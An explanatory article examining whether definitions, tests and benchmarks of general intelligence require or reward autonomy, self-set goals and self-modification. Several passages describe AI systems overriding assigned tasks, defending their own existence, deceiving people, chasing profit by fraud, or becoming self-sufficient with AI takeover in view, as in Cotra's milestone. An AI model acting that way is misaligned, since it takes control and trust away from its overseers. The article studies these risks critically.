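# Do tests of general intelligence reward hazardous AI designs?

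## What do autonomy, self-set goals and self-modification mean in a test of intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Researchers dispute the exact definition, and the dispute has spread well beyond technical papers. In September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that its new model Astra might be AGI or very close to it. Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions. By other definitions, today's systems still lack essential faculties.

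Autonomy means carrying out a task over many steps without a person approving or correcting them. Self-set goals are final aims that a system chooses for itself. Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), code, memory or successors.

Some researchers treat such properties as marks of intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* included "autonomous self-control" in its description of AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes that description before setting out its own framework. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people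 at most economically valuable work. Regulators treat the same properties as hazards. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models, lists the abilities to operate autonomously and to self-improve as possible sources of large-scale risk, along with cyberattack and weapons capabilities.

The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy both to define AI systems and to help decide which models pose a systemic risk. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" which may also adapt after deployment. Recital 111 lists a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the criteria for designating it a systemic risk. The European Commission advises that these factors can be decisive for models that run inside agents. Any degree of autonomy meets the definition,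 but the designation depends partly on how much a model has. Readers therefore learn very little from "this system is autonomous" unless they also know what kind of autonomy it has and how far it goes.

### One model, three jobs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To do more, it needs a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it act in pursuit of a goal.

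The same model can be set up in three ways. In the first, a person asks what generative AI has done to the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022, and the model replies in a few paragraphs and stops. This is tool AI, which performs a bounded task when asked and takes no further action of its own. In the second, the model has a browser, a code editor and a folder for its files, and a person tells it to produce a full report on the same question. It searches, downloads datasets, runs an analysis, discards half of it and writes the report. In the third, it has the same equipment and a standing instruction to find worthwhile projects and carry them out, but no one has given it a topic.

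The weights are identical in all three cases. What changed is the equipment, the instruction and how much people left to the system.

### Mild and strong forms

Autonomy, self-set goals and self-modification each have a mild form, which would alarm few people, and a strong form, which most safety researchers have in mind when they object.

| Property | Mild form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Finishing a long task without help | Acting with no one able to intervene |
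| Self-set goals | Choosing subgoals that serve a given aim | Choosing final aims |
| Self-modification | Keeping notes, learning from experience | Rewriting one's own code or training a successor |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the source of the economics question above, describes five levels of autonomy. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. At the first level, the user runs the project and the agent suggests search terms. At the second, they divide the work, and the agent reports a paywall and waits for instructions. At the third, the agent leads but consults the user on its plan. At the fourth, it returns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a password or sign-off. At the fifth, it delivers the finished report, and the user cannot give input but can watch an activity log and use an emergency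 off-switch.

So even at the top of that scale, somebody can still stop the machine. The strongest form of autonomy begins where the means of stopping it is missing or no longer works. The difference is hard to see from results. An agent whose supervisor watched for six hours and never needed to intervene can produce the same report as an agent whose supervisor had no way to intervene. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, write that higher autonomy requires reducing the "frequency and strength" of outside direction, but one can fall without the other. Making oversight rare is a much milder change than making it ineffective. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents on a single scale, on which risk rises as the user's input falls.

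With goals the line runs between means and ends. The report-writing agent may decide to fetch employment figures before wage figures, and nobody told it to, but the report is still the aim. Any system that plans does this. Burnell and colleagues list breaking a problem into sub-goals as an ordinary part of problem solving. Strictly speaking, then, the mild form is not a case of self-set goals at all, although the same phrase often covers both. (Subgoals are not all innocent either: some, called instrumental goals, such as keeping access or gaining resources, help with almost any other aim.)

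The agent told to find its own projects is an intermediate case. If its brief is to find questions about employment that a newspaper's readers would care about, its choice of project still serves somebody else's end. If the brief is only to "do something worthwhile", nearly all the content of the aim has to come from the system. Nobody picked or approved that particular aim, even though the model's preferences come from its training and people therefore caused it to have every aim it has. For anyone who has to answer for the system's conduct, the lack of approval matters more than the causal history.

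An agent can be highly autonomous without setting its own goals. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a user makes the initial request even at level five. Conversely, an agent could in principle choose its own final aims but ask permission before every step.

The definition of self-modification should specify lasting change, because what a model picks up within a conversation disappears when the conversation ends, unless something stores it. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only in training or within such a session, and argue that robust systems should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. An agent can do this in a modest way by reading a notes file at the start of each job. A person can open that file and delete a line, but can't edit altered weights this way. The Commission's list of risk sources has separate entries for learning new tasks, self-improvement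 and automating AI research. The third entry matters here because an agent that trains a successor may leave its own weights untouched and still make a lasting change in another system.

### Capability, propensity and permission

Capability is what a system can do when someone asks it to and equips it for the job. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Permission is the tools, access and freedom to act without approval that people give it. When the report-writing agent meets a paywall, capability is whether it could get round it, propensity is whether it would try, and permission is whether it has a browser and may act without approval.

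The first two behave differently in a test. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model of exam performance, in which the probability of getting an item right is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the item's difficulty, a the sharpness of the item, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

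P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ mark the ends of an ideal band, and A rescales the peak to 1. Too little of the tendency hurts, and so does too much. One of their items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, or $500 with a 1% chance. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system grabs at the $500 and an overcautious one settles for the $10, though both may be perfectly able to do the sum.

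They then pushed six families of language models towards one end or the other of traits such as risk aversion. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The traits were simple (one was a preference for red over blue), so this is good evidence that propensities can be measured but rather weak evidence about something like a tendency to resist correction. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits.

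Permission is what people control most directly. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), engineers at ExxonMobil, give each agent one rating for what it could do and another for what it may do. The capability rating sets an upper limit on the permission rating, and reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable. That depends largely on whether an action can be undone. A change to stored source code can be, but a command to a running chemical process may not be. The engineers compare this to employment, where a person may be fully able to do a job alone and still need a signature. They expect most real applications to stay at the lower three of their five permission levels. At the fifth, informally labelled "mind off", people's only role is to set policies and boundaries beforehand.

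The Commission's code uses the same three categories and lists autonomy under two of them. The ability to operate autonomously is listed under capabilities, and the degree of autonomy that human oversight leaves to a model is listed under "affordances", which roughly means permission. The propensities it lists include "goal-pursuing" and harmful resistance to having one's goals changed.

Confusing autonomy with ability leads to bad risk estimates. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself. A fully autonomous agent passes. Another, built to wait for approvals, fails and looks safer. Yet if one click from a user would let the second agent do the same, the two are about equally risky. Failure may also be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having a capability from showing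 it in a test, and a poor harness may prevent a model from showing a capability it has.

The separation is imperfect because equipment changes what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including the harness. They concede the odd result that a model then becomes more intelligent whenever someone improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer when handed a calculator.

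### From a property to a score

A definition states what counts as AGI but need not include a way to check for it. A thought-experiment test describes a situation in which a machine would show its intelligence. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, for example, a person exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is human. Turing set no fixed list of questions. Morris and colleagues point out that language models now pass some versions of the game, and that in practice it often shows how easily people are fooled.

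A benchmark is more concrete. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. OSWorld, for instance, consists of 369 tasks on an ordinary computer. A milestone is a result that developers, investors or the public treat as progress towards AGI, such as a benchmark score, a product launch or a company's announcement. A roadmap sets out what an organisation plans to build and in what order. One sentence can serve as more than one of these. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI, and building AGI is also the company's purpose.

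Scoring rules deserve the closest attention because they can reward autonomy even when the benchmark never mentions it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, gives a point for each one completed correctly, and has no person available to answer questions. The instructions for 20 of the tasks are ambiguous. One agent stops on those 20 to ask what the user meant, gets no answer, and scores 80. A second agent guesses, is right half the time, and scores 90. It gains ten points by acting without clarification, but it also does ten tasks wrong without telling anyone, and those errors score the same as stopping to ask.

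In the formula for propensities, if b₂, the upper end of the ideal band, goes to infinity, the second curve disappears and only the formula for capability remains. The benchmark's mistake is to score the tendency to press on alone as if b₂ were infinite. It never penalises an excess, so it treats the tendency as a skill of which more is always better. Most existing evaluations of agents' autonomy also rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

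### Four ways to treat a property

A test can require a property, reward it without requiring it, exclude it, or do none of these. The economics report can illustrate all four cases for autonomy. The test requires autonomy if any message to a person during the run voids the result. It rewards autonomy without requiring it if the agent may ask questions, but the clock runs while it waits for replies and faster reports score higher. It excludes autonomy if a report counts only when a person has approved the plan and each download. It does none of these if it consists instead of forty separate questions about the economy, each answered in a single reply, because there are no intermediate steps for anyone to approve.

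The mild and strong forms need to be judged separately. A test that lets an agent keep notes between tasks but freezes its weights may well reward mild self-modification and exclude one strong kind. The judgment has to be based on the tasks and the scoring together, rather than on what the test was intended to measure. The 100-task benchmark may have been intended only to measure competence, but its rule still rewards autonomy.

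Definitions are harder to classify because they often don't specify how to score a system. Some deliberately leave autonomy out of the rating. Morris and colleagues, for example, rate a system's AGI level separately from its autonomy level. They also count knowing when to ask a person for help among the abilities that generality requires. A system uses that ability when it makes a hand-back, a decision to stop and return a task or question to a person. A test that voids the run at the first message to a person cannot give credit for a hand-back.

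## Which definitions and proposed tests of general intelligence require these properties?

Researchers have never agreed on a single definition of general intelligence to check for these properties. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) cites a survey from two decades earlier that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and argues that today's leading definitions of AGI measure different quantities rather than one quantity in different ways. The results of any audit therefore depend on which proposals it includes. The table below covers twenty-four. Nineteen are well known or typical, and it includes the other five because they give independence unusual weight.

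Six of the nineteen are tests that somebody could in principle run: Alan Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test, Nils Nilsson's employment test, Steve Wozniak's coffee test, Ben Goertzel's robot student test and Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists all but Suleyman's, and adds that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

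The other thirteen are definitions or frameworks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives its definition as a formula. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds its definition from human intelligence tests. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) has a one-line definition close to the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book. Others come from François Chollet, Murray Shanahan, Mark Gubrud, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas with Peter Norvig. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described the system they hope to build.

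The table includes five definitions and tests that stress independence, two of which are taken from papers that quote them. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes a definition by Roli and colleagues, and *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes the Tong Test. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines AGI as an artificial scientist. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a series of levels. "Self-sufficient AI" comes from Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra edits.

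The table uses the four codes from the previous section, where "omits" means that the wording leaves the matter open. In the goals column, "excludes" means that the tester sets the aim beforehand, so a system that pursued a different aim would fail. Entries for autonomy and self-modification refer to the mild form unless marked "strong".

| Proposal | What decides the coding | Autonomy | Self-set goals | Self-modification |
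|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | A person asks, the machine replies | Omits | Excludes | Omits |
| Gubrud | "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" | Rewards | Omits | Requires |
| Legg and Goertzel's early usage | "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do" | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Lovelace Test | Output that the designers cannot explain | Omits | Omits | Rewards (strong) |
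| Employment test | Paid human tasks "could be automated" | Requires | Excludes | Omits |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | "autonomous self-control"; "learn to solve new problems" | Requires | Omits | Requires |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward from the environment | Requires | Excludes | Rewards |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a strange kitchen | Requires | Excludes | Omits |
| Robot student test | Earn a university degree | Requires | Excludes | Requires |
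| Shanahan | "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human" | Omits | Omits | Requires |
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems" | Requires | Omits | Omits |
| Chollet | "skill-acquisition efficiency" | Omits | Excludes | Rewards |
| Suleyman's test | Turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 | Requires | Excludes | Omits |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Breadth of topics, tasks and languages | Omits | Omits | Omits |
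| Morris and colleagues | AGI "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy"; must learn new skills | Omits | Omits | Requires |
| *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* | "(semi-)autonomous, adaptive computer systems" | Requires | Omits | Requires |
| Anthropic's "powerful AI" | Receives tasks, then "does those tasks autonomously" | Requires | Excludes | Omits |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Planning for "a specific goal"; 10% for storing memories | Omits | Excludes | Requires |
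| Burnell and colleagues | "Goal setting and maintenance"; learning; memory | Omits | Rewards | Requires |
| Roli and colleagues | "identify and refine its goals autonomously, without human intervention" | Requires | Requires | Omits |
| Tong Test | "self-driven" | Requires | Requires | Omits |
| Bennett | "requires autonomy, agency, motives" | Requires | Rewards | Requires |
| Chojecki | Scores for autonomy, self-revision and self-improvement | Requires | Excludes | Requires (strong) |
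| Self-sufficient AI | Copying continues after every human dies | Requires (strong) | Omits | Requires |

### Tests that hand over a task

In Turing's game, a person directs every turn, and the machine has one fixed aim, to pass for human. Turing did consider whether a machine could show initiative. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees at once all the consequences of the instructions they give. On that account, a machine can surprise its makers while doing exactly what they told it, without needing an aim of its own.

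Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought this was too lenient. To pass their Lovelace Test of 2001, a machine must produce something, such as a story, by a process it can repeat, and its designers must be unable to explain the result from what they know of its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions. A machine that had rewritten its own code could meet the second condition more easily, although an ordinary neural network may be opaque enough without changing anything. Few safety engineers would want developers to aim for a machine whose output they cannot explain.

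Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to go into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Gary Marcus has proposed a similar test, in which a machine must work as a competent cook in any kitchen. The coffee test requires autonomy, because a robot that needed guidance at every step would fail. The autonomy is very mild, since the tester can watch the robot and switch it off. The robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree, so the machine must also retain what it learns over years.

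Nilsson argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would mean that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated", a line quoted in the table of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). The coding reflects the hours of unchecked work that most jobs include. But employees also have managers, budgets and decisions that need a signature, and a machine doing the same job could have them too. Nilsson favoured building machines that people could teach, but his test counts only the jobs a machine can do, so one that arrived fully trained would pass. Anthropic's description also resembles a job, in which the system works alone for days or weeks but asks for clarification when it needs to.

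Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, proposed a test that gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1,000,000. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind like the test's emphasis on complex, real-world tasks. But they warn that using profit as the only target could introduce alignment risks, where a system pursues something other than what people want.

In the coffee test, a cup of coffee is more or less all the tester wants. Suleyman's test would give the same score whether the million dollars came from a good product, a fraud or a database of stolen cards. It is still probably the most hazardous of the six to train for, even though it leaves the machine no choice of final aim. Giving the machine its goal helps only if that goal accurately describes what people want.

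### What "autonomous" meant in the early definitions

Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He defined it as covering systems usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell and colleagues quote his sentence without the words "industrial or military". Gubrud's wording does not strictly require autonomy, since a usable system has a user. But some phases of a military operation leave no time for human approval, so a system that could act without it would fit the definition better.

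Goertzel and Pennachin's "autonomous self-control" is harder to code because it could describe a system that regulates its own conduct or one that nobody else controls. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction between weak and strong autonomy. A weakly autonomous system uses its own judgment about how to reach goals that come from outside. A strongly autonomous system sets its own goals and values, which the table lists under self-set goals rather than autonomy. The weak reading fits Goertzel and Pennachin's definition better, because they ask only for "a reasonable degree" of self-control and the rest of their sentence is about solving problems. The strong reading would change one entry in the goals column from "omits" to "requires". The 2023 wording, "(semi-)autonomous", is even looser.

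### Intelligence as a formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent at all, human, animal or machine. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is a rule that maps everything the agent has seen and done so far to its next action. An environment μ is a program that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

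Suppose there were only two environments, one taking 3 bits to describe and the other 6, so that their weights were 1/8 and 1/64. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the more complex one would score 0.1 + 0.00625, or about 0.106. Reversing those rewards would give a score of about 0.063. Simpler environments count for more, but a high score on the full measure still requires competence across a huge range of environments.

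Legg and Hutter's formula requires autonomy, because an agent has to act cycle after cycle to do well, and the formula includes no third party who approves its actions. An agent that only watched would collect whatever reward happened to arrive. The goal comes entirely from outside, and an agent gets no credit for aims of its own. Legg and Hutter took this idea from animal experiments, in which the experimenter guides a rat with food because nobody can explain the task to it. They use reward for machines because a machine may not understand commands either. They concede that this mixes the ability to solve a task with the ability to work out what the task is.

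Of the two forms of self-modification, the formula rewards only learning. The agent's rule π can draw on the agent's whole history, but nothing that happens in an environment can alter π, so the agent cannot rewrite itself.

Bennett points out that the definition treats intelligence and goals as separable. It therefore fits the "orthogonality thesis", the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He objects that K depends on the choice of reference computer, and that a suitable choice can make any agent appear optimal. He also objects that K is impossible to compute exactly, so in practice people use approximations. Both problems make Υ less useful as a practical test, but neither affects where the goal comes from.

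Chollet's 2019 definition derives from this one but drops the requirement to act. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has already met. If two chess programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach equal strength, one after ten thousand practice games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A system could score well by solving short puzzles that somebody else chooses. It must learn, but it needs to retain what it learns only until the task ends, though retaining it longer is useful.

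### Definitions built from human abilities

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the definitions they reviewed. A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. It should consider both the breadth and quality of performance. It should cover mental tasks, including the ability to learn new ones, but not physical tasks. It should depend on a system's potential rather than its deployment, use tasks that people value in real life, and describe a series of levels instead of a single threshold.

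The principle about potential matters most here. If AGI meant a system that had replaced a certain share of workers, a system would have to be released into the world to qualify. Morris and colleagues object that this requirement adds legal, social and safety obstacles unrelated to ability. Under their definition, a system can qualify in a sealed test environment. In the previous section's terms, the definition depends on capability and leaves permission to whoever runs the system.

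"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability, on six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but nobody has to use them. According to the paper, full autonomy will probably require a system at least as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at most mental tasks, and its example risks are misalignment and concentration of power. The paper assumes that even a fully autonomous agent will know when to consult people.

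Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results, and give ten abilities 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
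- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Planning accounts for 1% of the total. The sample question asks for a plan for a 14-day trip to three European cities, with fixed lengths of stay, a friend to meet between certain dates and a limited set of direct flights. The goal is clearly external, but the answer is a timetable, so the system doesn't need permission to book anything.

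In practice, the definition of AGI proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues favours self-modification, because it requires a system to store long-term memories. AGI means a score of 100%, so a system that cannot retain new experience cannot qualify. In 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe very long inputs and external search, which are workarounds similar to keeping a file of notes, as "capability contortions" that hide the missing memory. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, but changes to weights are harder to inspect than notes.

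The same paper distinguishes general intelligence from several more alarming kinds of AI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development alone and produce markedly better systems. Either could arrive before or after AGI, and a developer could meet this definition of AGI without building either one.

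Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework, also from Google DeepMind, compares systems with a broad sample of adults on ten faculties. It lists "goal setting and maintenance" under executive functions and defines it as the ability to set and keep goals that organise action. It doesn't specify whether these are final goals or steps towards someone else's. A system that only broke down assigned goals could presumably pass, but a test of goal setting might well favour one that set its own.

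More surprisingly, the list of abilities that a generally intelligent system "should be expected to exhibit" includes deception and persuasion, under social skills. Burnell and colleagues say that either might count as harmful, depending on the context. They exclude propensities, including risk-taking and alignment with human values, from the framework, although they call them critical for decisions about deployment. A system that could deceive people but never did would therefore have the same profile as one that deceived them whenever that was to its advantage.

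There is a reasonable case for testing such abilities, since people who oversee a model need to know whether it could mislead them. Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous abilities in a benchmark, provided the tests run in isolation, but they worry that a public version would show malicious users what to optimise for. Counting deception towards general intelligence goes further than testing for it, because it treats an inability to deceive as a shortcoming.

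### Proposals built around independence

Chojecki's scale, named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, runs from fixed office automation at level 0 to "Full AGI" at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5. It scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes. The autonomy score is based on the number of actions a system takes without interruption, up to a cap. If the cap is 100, a system that stops after 40 actions to ask a question scores 0.4 for that task before some rescaling, however good the question, while one that continues to 100 gets the full mark.

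The self-revision axis measures improvements that a system makes to its own model, policy or workflow. In one of Chojecki's examples, an agent builds itself a new search index and its score on held-back tasks rises from 0.78 to 0.84. An unchanged copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so the gain from the new index is 0.04. If the agent proposed, implemented and checked the change almost entirely alone, that gain gets a weight of 0.9 and counts as 0.036. It would count for less if people had done more of the checking.

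An overall index combines the ten axes as a weighted geometric mean, with the largest weight on self-revision. A zero on any axis makes the index zero, so a model that never revises itself scores zero even with perfect marks on the other nine. The two lowest levels have no self-revision by definition, so a scripted office macro and a capable language-model agent both score zero.

Chojecki then defines a self-improvement coefficient,

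κ = (change in the index) / (resources the agent has spent).

If the index rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while the agent uses 200 hours of computing, κ, the average gain per hour, is 0.0003. To qualify as full AGI, a system must keep κ above a published threshold across domains and score at least 0.90 for autonomy and 0.60 for self-revision. It must also find and install new tools by itself, and keep working with "zero human patches" when websites and software libraries change.

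Chojecki justifies these conditions by arguing that people usually judge AGI by results, and that a system tuned to one frozen set of tasks may fail when the world changes. This is a fair reason to require robustness, but not to disqualify a system because a human repaired it. That condition makes the scale require independence as well as robustness. The tester still sets the tasks, so even on this scale a system gets no credit for setting its own final aims.

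Chojecki treats moving up the scale as a goal. The paper includes a "reproducible playbook" for getting from "Baby AGI" to full AGI, and a proof that a baby AGI becomes superintelligent after a finite amount of spending. The proof depends almost entirely on the assumptions that self-improvement accelerates according to a given law and that every axis keeps rising at no less than a fixed rate until it passes its threshold. The axis for robots includes a safety score, which drops to zero after one critical accident, but this axis has no weight for software-only agents.

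Bennett's artificial scientist is also a target. He counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can choose priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments. He thinks this requires autonomy, agency, motives, an understanding of cause and effect, and a balance between exploring and using what one knows. But the system need not choose its own motives. Bennett holds that a body implies a set of goals, so the body's designer would have supplied them. A system with its own aims still has some advantage in choosing research priorities, so the table codes having such aims as rewarded.

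Only Roli and colleagues and the Tong Test clearly require self-set goals. Roli and colleagues use the requirement to argue that AGI faces fundamental limits, and neither advocate nor warn against building agents that meet it. The Tong Test requires an agent to "go beyond human-defined tasks" and act from its own purpose. Yet it generates its supposedly unlimited tasks by sampling combinations of objects, actions, and physical and social conditions in a simulated world. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* objects that this method still scores an agent on problems somebody else has assembled. It proposes that evaluators observe how a system responds to a problem it cannot solve, and whether it turns its failed attempts into new concepts and purposes.

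*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) goes further still. At its highest level of goal formation, "Sovereign", a system "defines its own core purpose and overrides assigned tasks that conflict with it". That level could serve as a warning to regulators or a goal for developers. The scale is not in the table because it measures self-directed behaviour rather than intelligence.

In *Planned Obsolescence* at the start of 2026, Cotra proposed watching for a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, chips, power plants and robots that could keep making copies indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This clearly requires lasting learning, because the systems would have to repair their own machinery, find raw materials and eventually make scientific discoveries. They might also shrink or streamline themselves to fit more copies on the same hardware. Cotra thought such a population was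 possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her milestone because it bears on AI takeover. Misaligned systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would also destroy themselves, so self-sufficiency is a sign that this restraint is gone. Morris and colleagues want a definition of AGI to ignore deployment, but Cotra considers it an advantage that her milestone depends on it. An AI that could run a power grid but has no robots and no access to a grid is not yet what she is warning about.

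### How many proposals require each property?

| Property | Requires | Rewards | Omits | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 14 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Self-set goals | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Self-modification | 11 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

The claim that "many" definitions and tests require these properties holds for autonomy and self-modification, but only in their mild forms. Of the twenty-four proposals, fourteen require a system to work through a task without help, and eleven require it to learn in a way that lasts. Only Chojecki's proposal requires the strong form of self-modification, and only self-sufficient AI, which Cotra offers as a warning, requires a system to manage with nobody left to intervene.

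The claim that definitions and tests of general intelligence require these properties is mostly wrong for self-set goals. Only two of the 24 proposals require them, and both are among the five included because they emphasize independence. Of the other nineteen, nine require autonomy, eight require self-modification and none requires self-set goals. *The Start Button Problem* concludes from the proposals it selected that developing AGI requires artificial agency. That conclusion is too strong, because a system could meet some definitions, such as Chollet's or Hendrycks and colleagues', by answering questions.

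Some of these codings, including those for Gubrud, Goertzel and Pennachin, and Bennett, could reasonably go the other way. Changing all three would leave the pattern much the same. Aguilera Briones, working alone, scored definitions and calls for independent scorers to repeat the exercise. The same caution applies to these totals.

None of the twenty-four proposals excludes autonomy or self-modification. Ten exclude self-set goals, but seldom for safety reasons. A tester has to decide in advance what counts as success, which is difficult when the system has not yet chosen its goal.

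## What do the benchmarks in use today reward?

To tell what a benchmark rewards, a reader needs to know what the system receives, what earns points, whether the system can ask a person for help, and whether it is penalized for exceeding its permission. Published descriptions usually say much more about the first two than the last two.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, uses a series of puzzle benchmarks to measure intelligence as he defines it. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third, a collection of 135 small games. On each turn the system sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking a cell. Nobody tells it how the game works or what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

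The score depends on economy. For each level that a system completes, it earns

(h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions that a fairly good human player needed and a is the number the system used. A cap stops the score from rising much above human level. If the human needed 10 actions, a system that takes 20 earns 25% and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

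ARC-AGI-3 requires autonomy, but in a setting that is about as harmless as possible. A system can't ask for help, because the last action in its reply goes straight to the game. It can find things out only by trying them, and every attempt adds to its action count. It also can't exceed its permissions, because the game accepts only a handful of moves and affects nothing outside itself.

The Foundation also lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities it tests. It calls this a "cornerstone of autonomy" and writes that the agent must decide what to aim for from "its own intrinsic drive" and cues in the game. In practice, the agent has to work out a goal that the designers chose. They programmed the winning state before anyone played, and the instructions to the model include the sentence "Your goal is to win". Suppose a level shows scattered blocks and a pattern in one corner. If a system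 guesses that it has to copy the pattern and is right, it completes the level by doing so. If it is wrong, it has wasted some moves. A system that preferred to sort the blocks by colour would score zero, even if it sorted them perfectly.

Despite the wording, ARC-AGI-3 excludes self-set goals, because a system has to infer a goal for which somebody else has already fixed the right answer. Human players make the same kind of inference, working out the conditions for completing a level from what they see on the screen, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026).

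Rewarding systems for inferring goals may still be a concern. A good assistant often has to work out what someone wants, but it can check its guess before doing anything with serious consequences. ARC-AGI-3 rewards acting on the best guess at once, which is sensible in a game where a mistake wastes one move, but much less so when a mistake could delete somebody's files.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" harness that uses OpenAI's own features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human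 player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

So the same weights scored 37 points higher with a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning turned off scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the standard harness. TNW also corrected its launch coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness.

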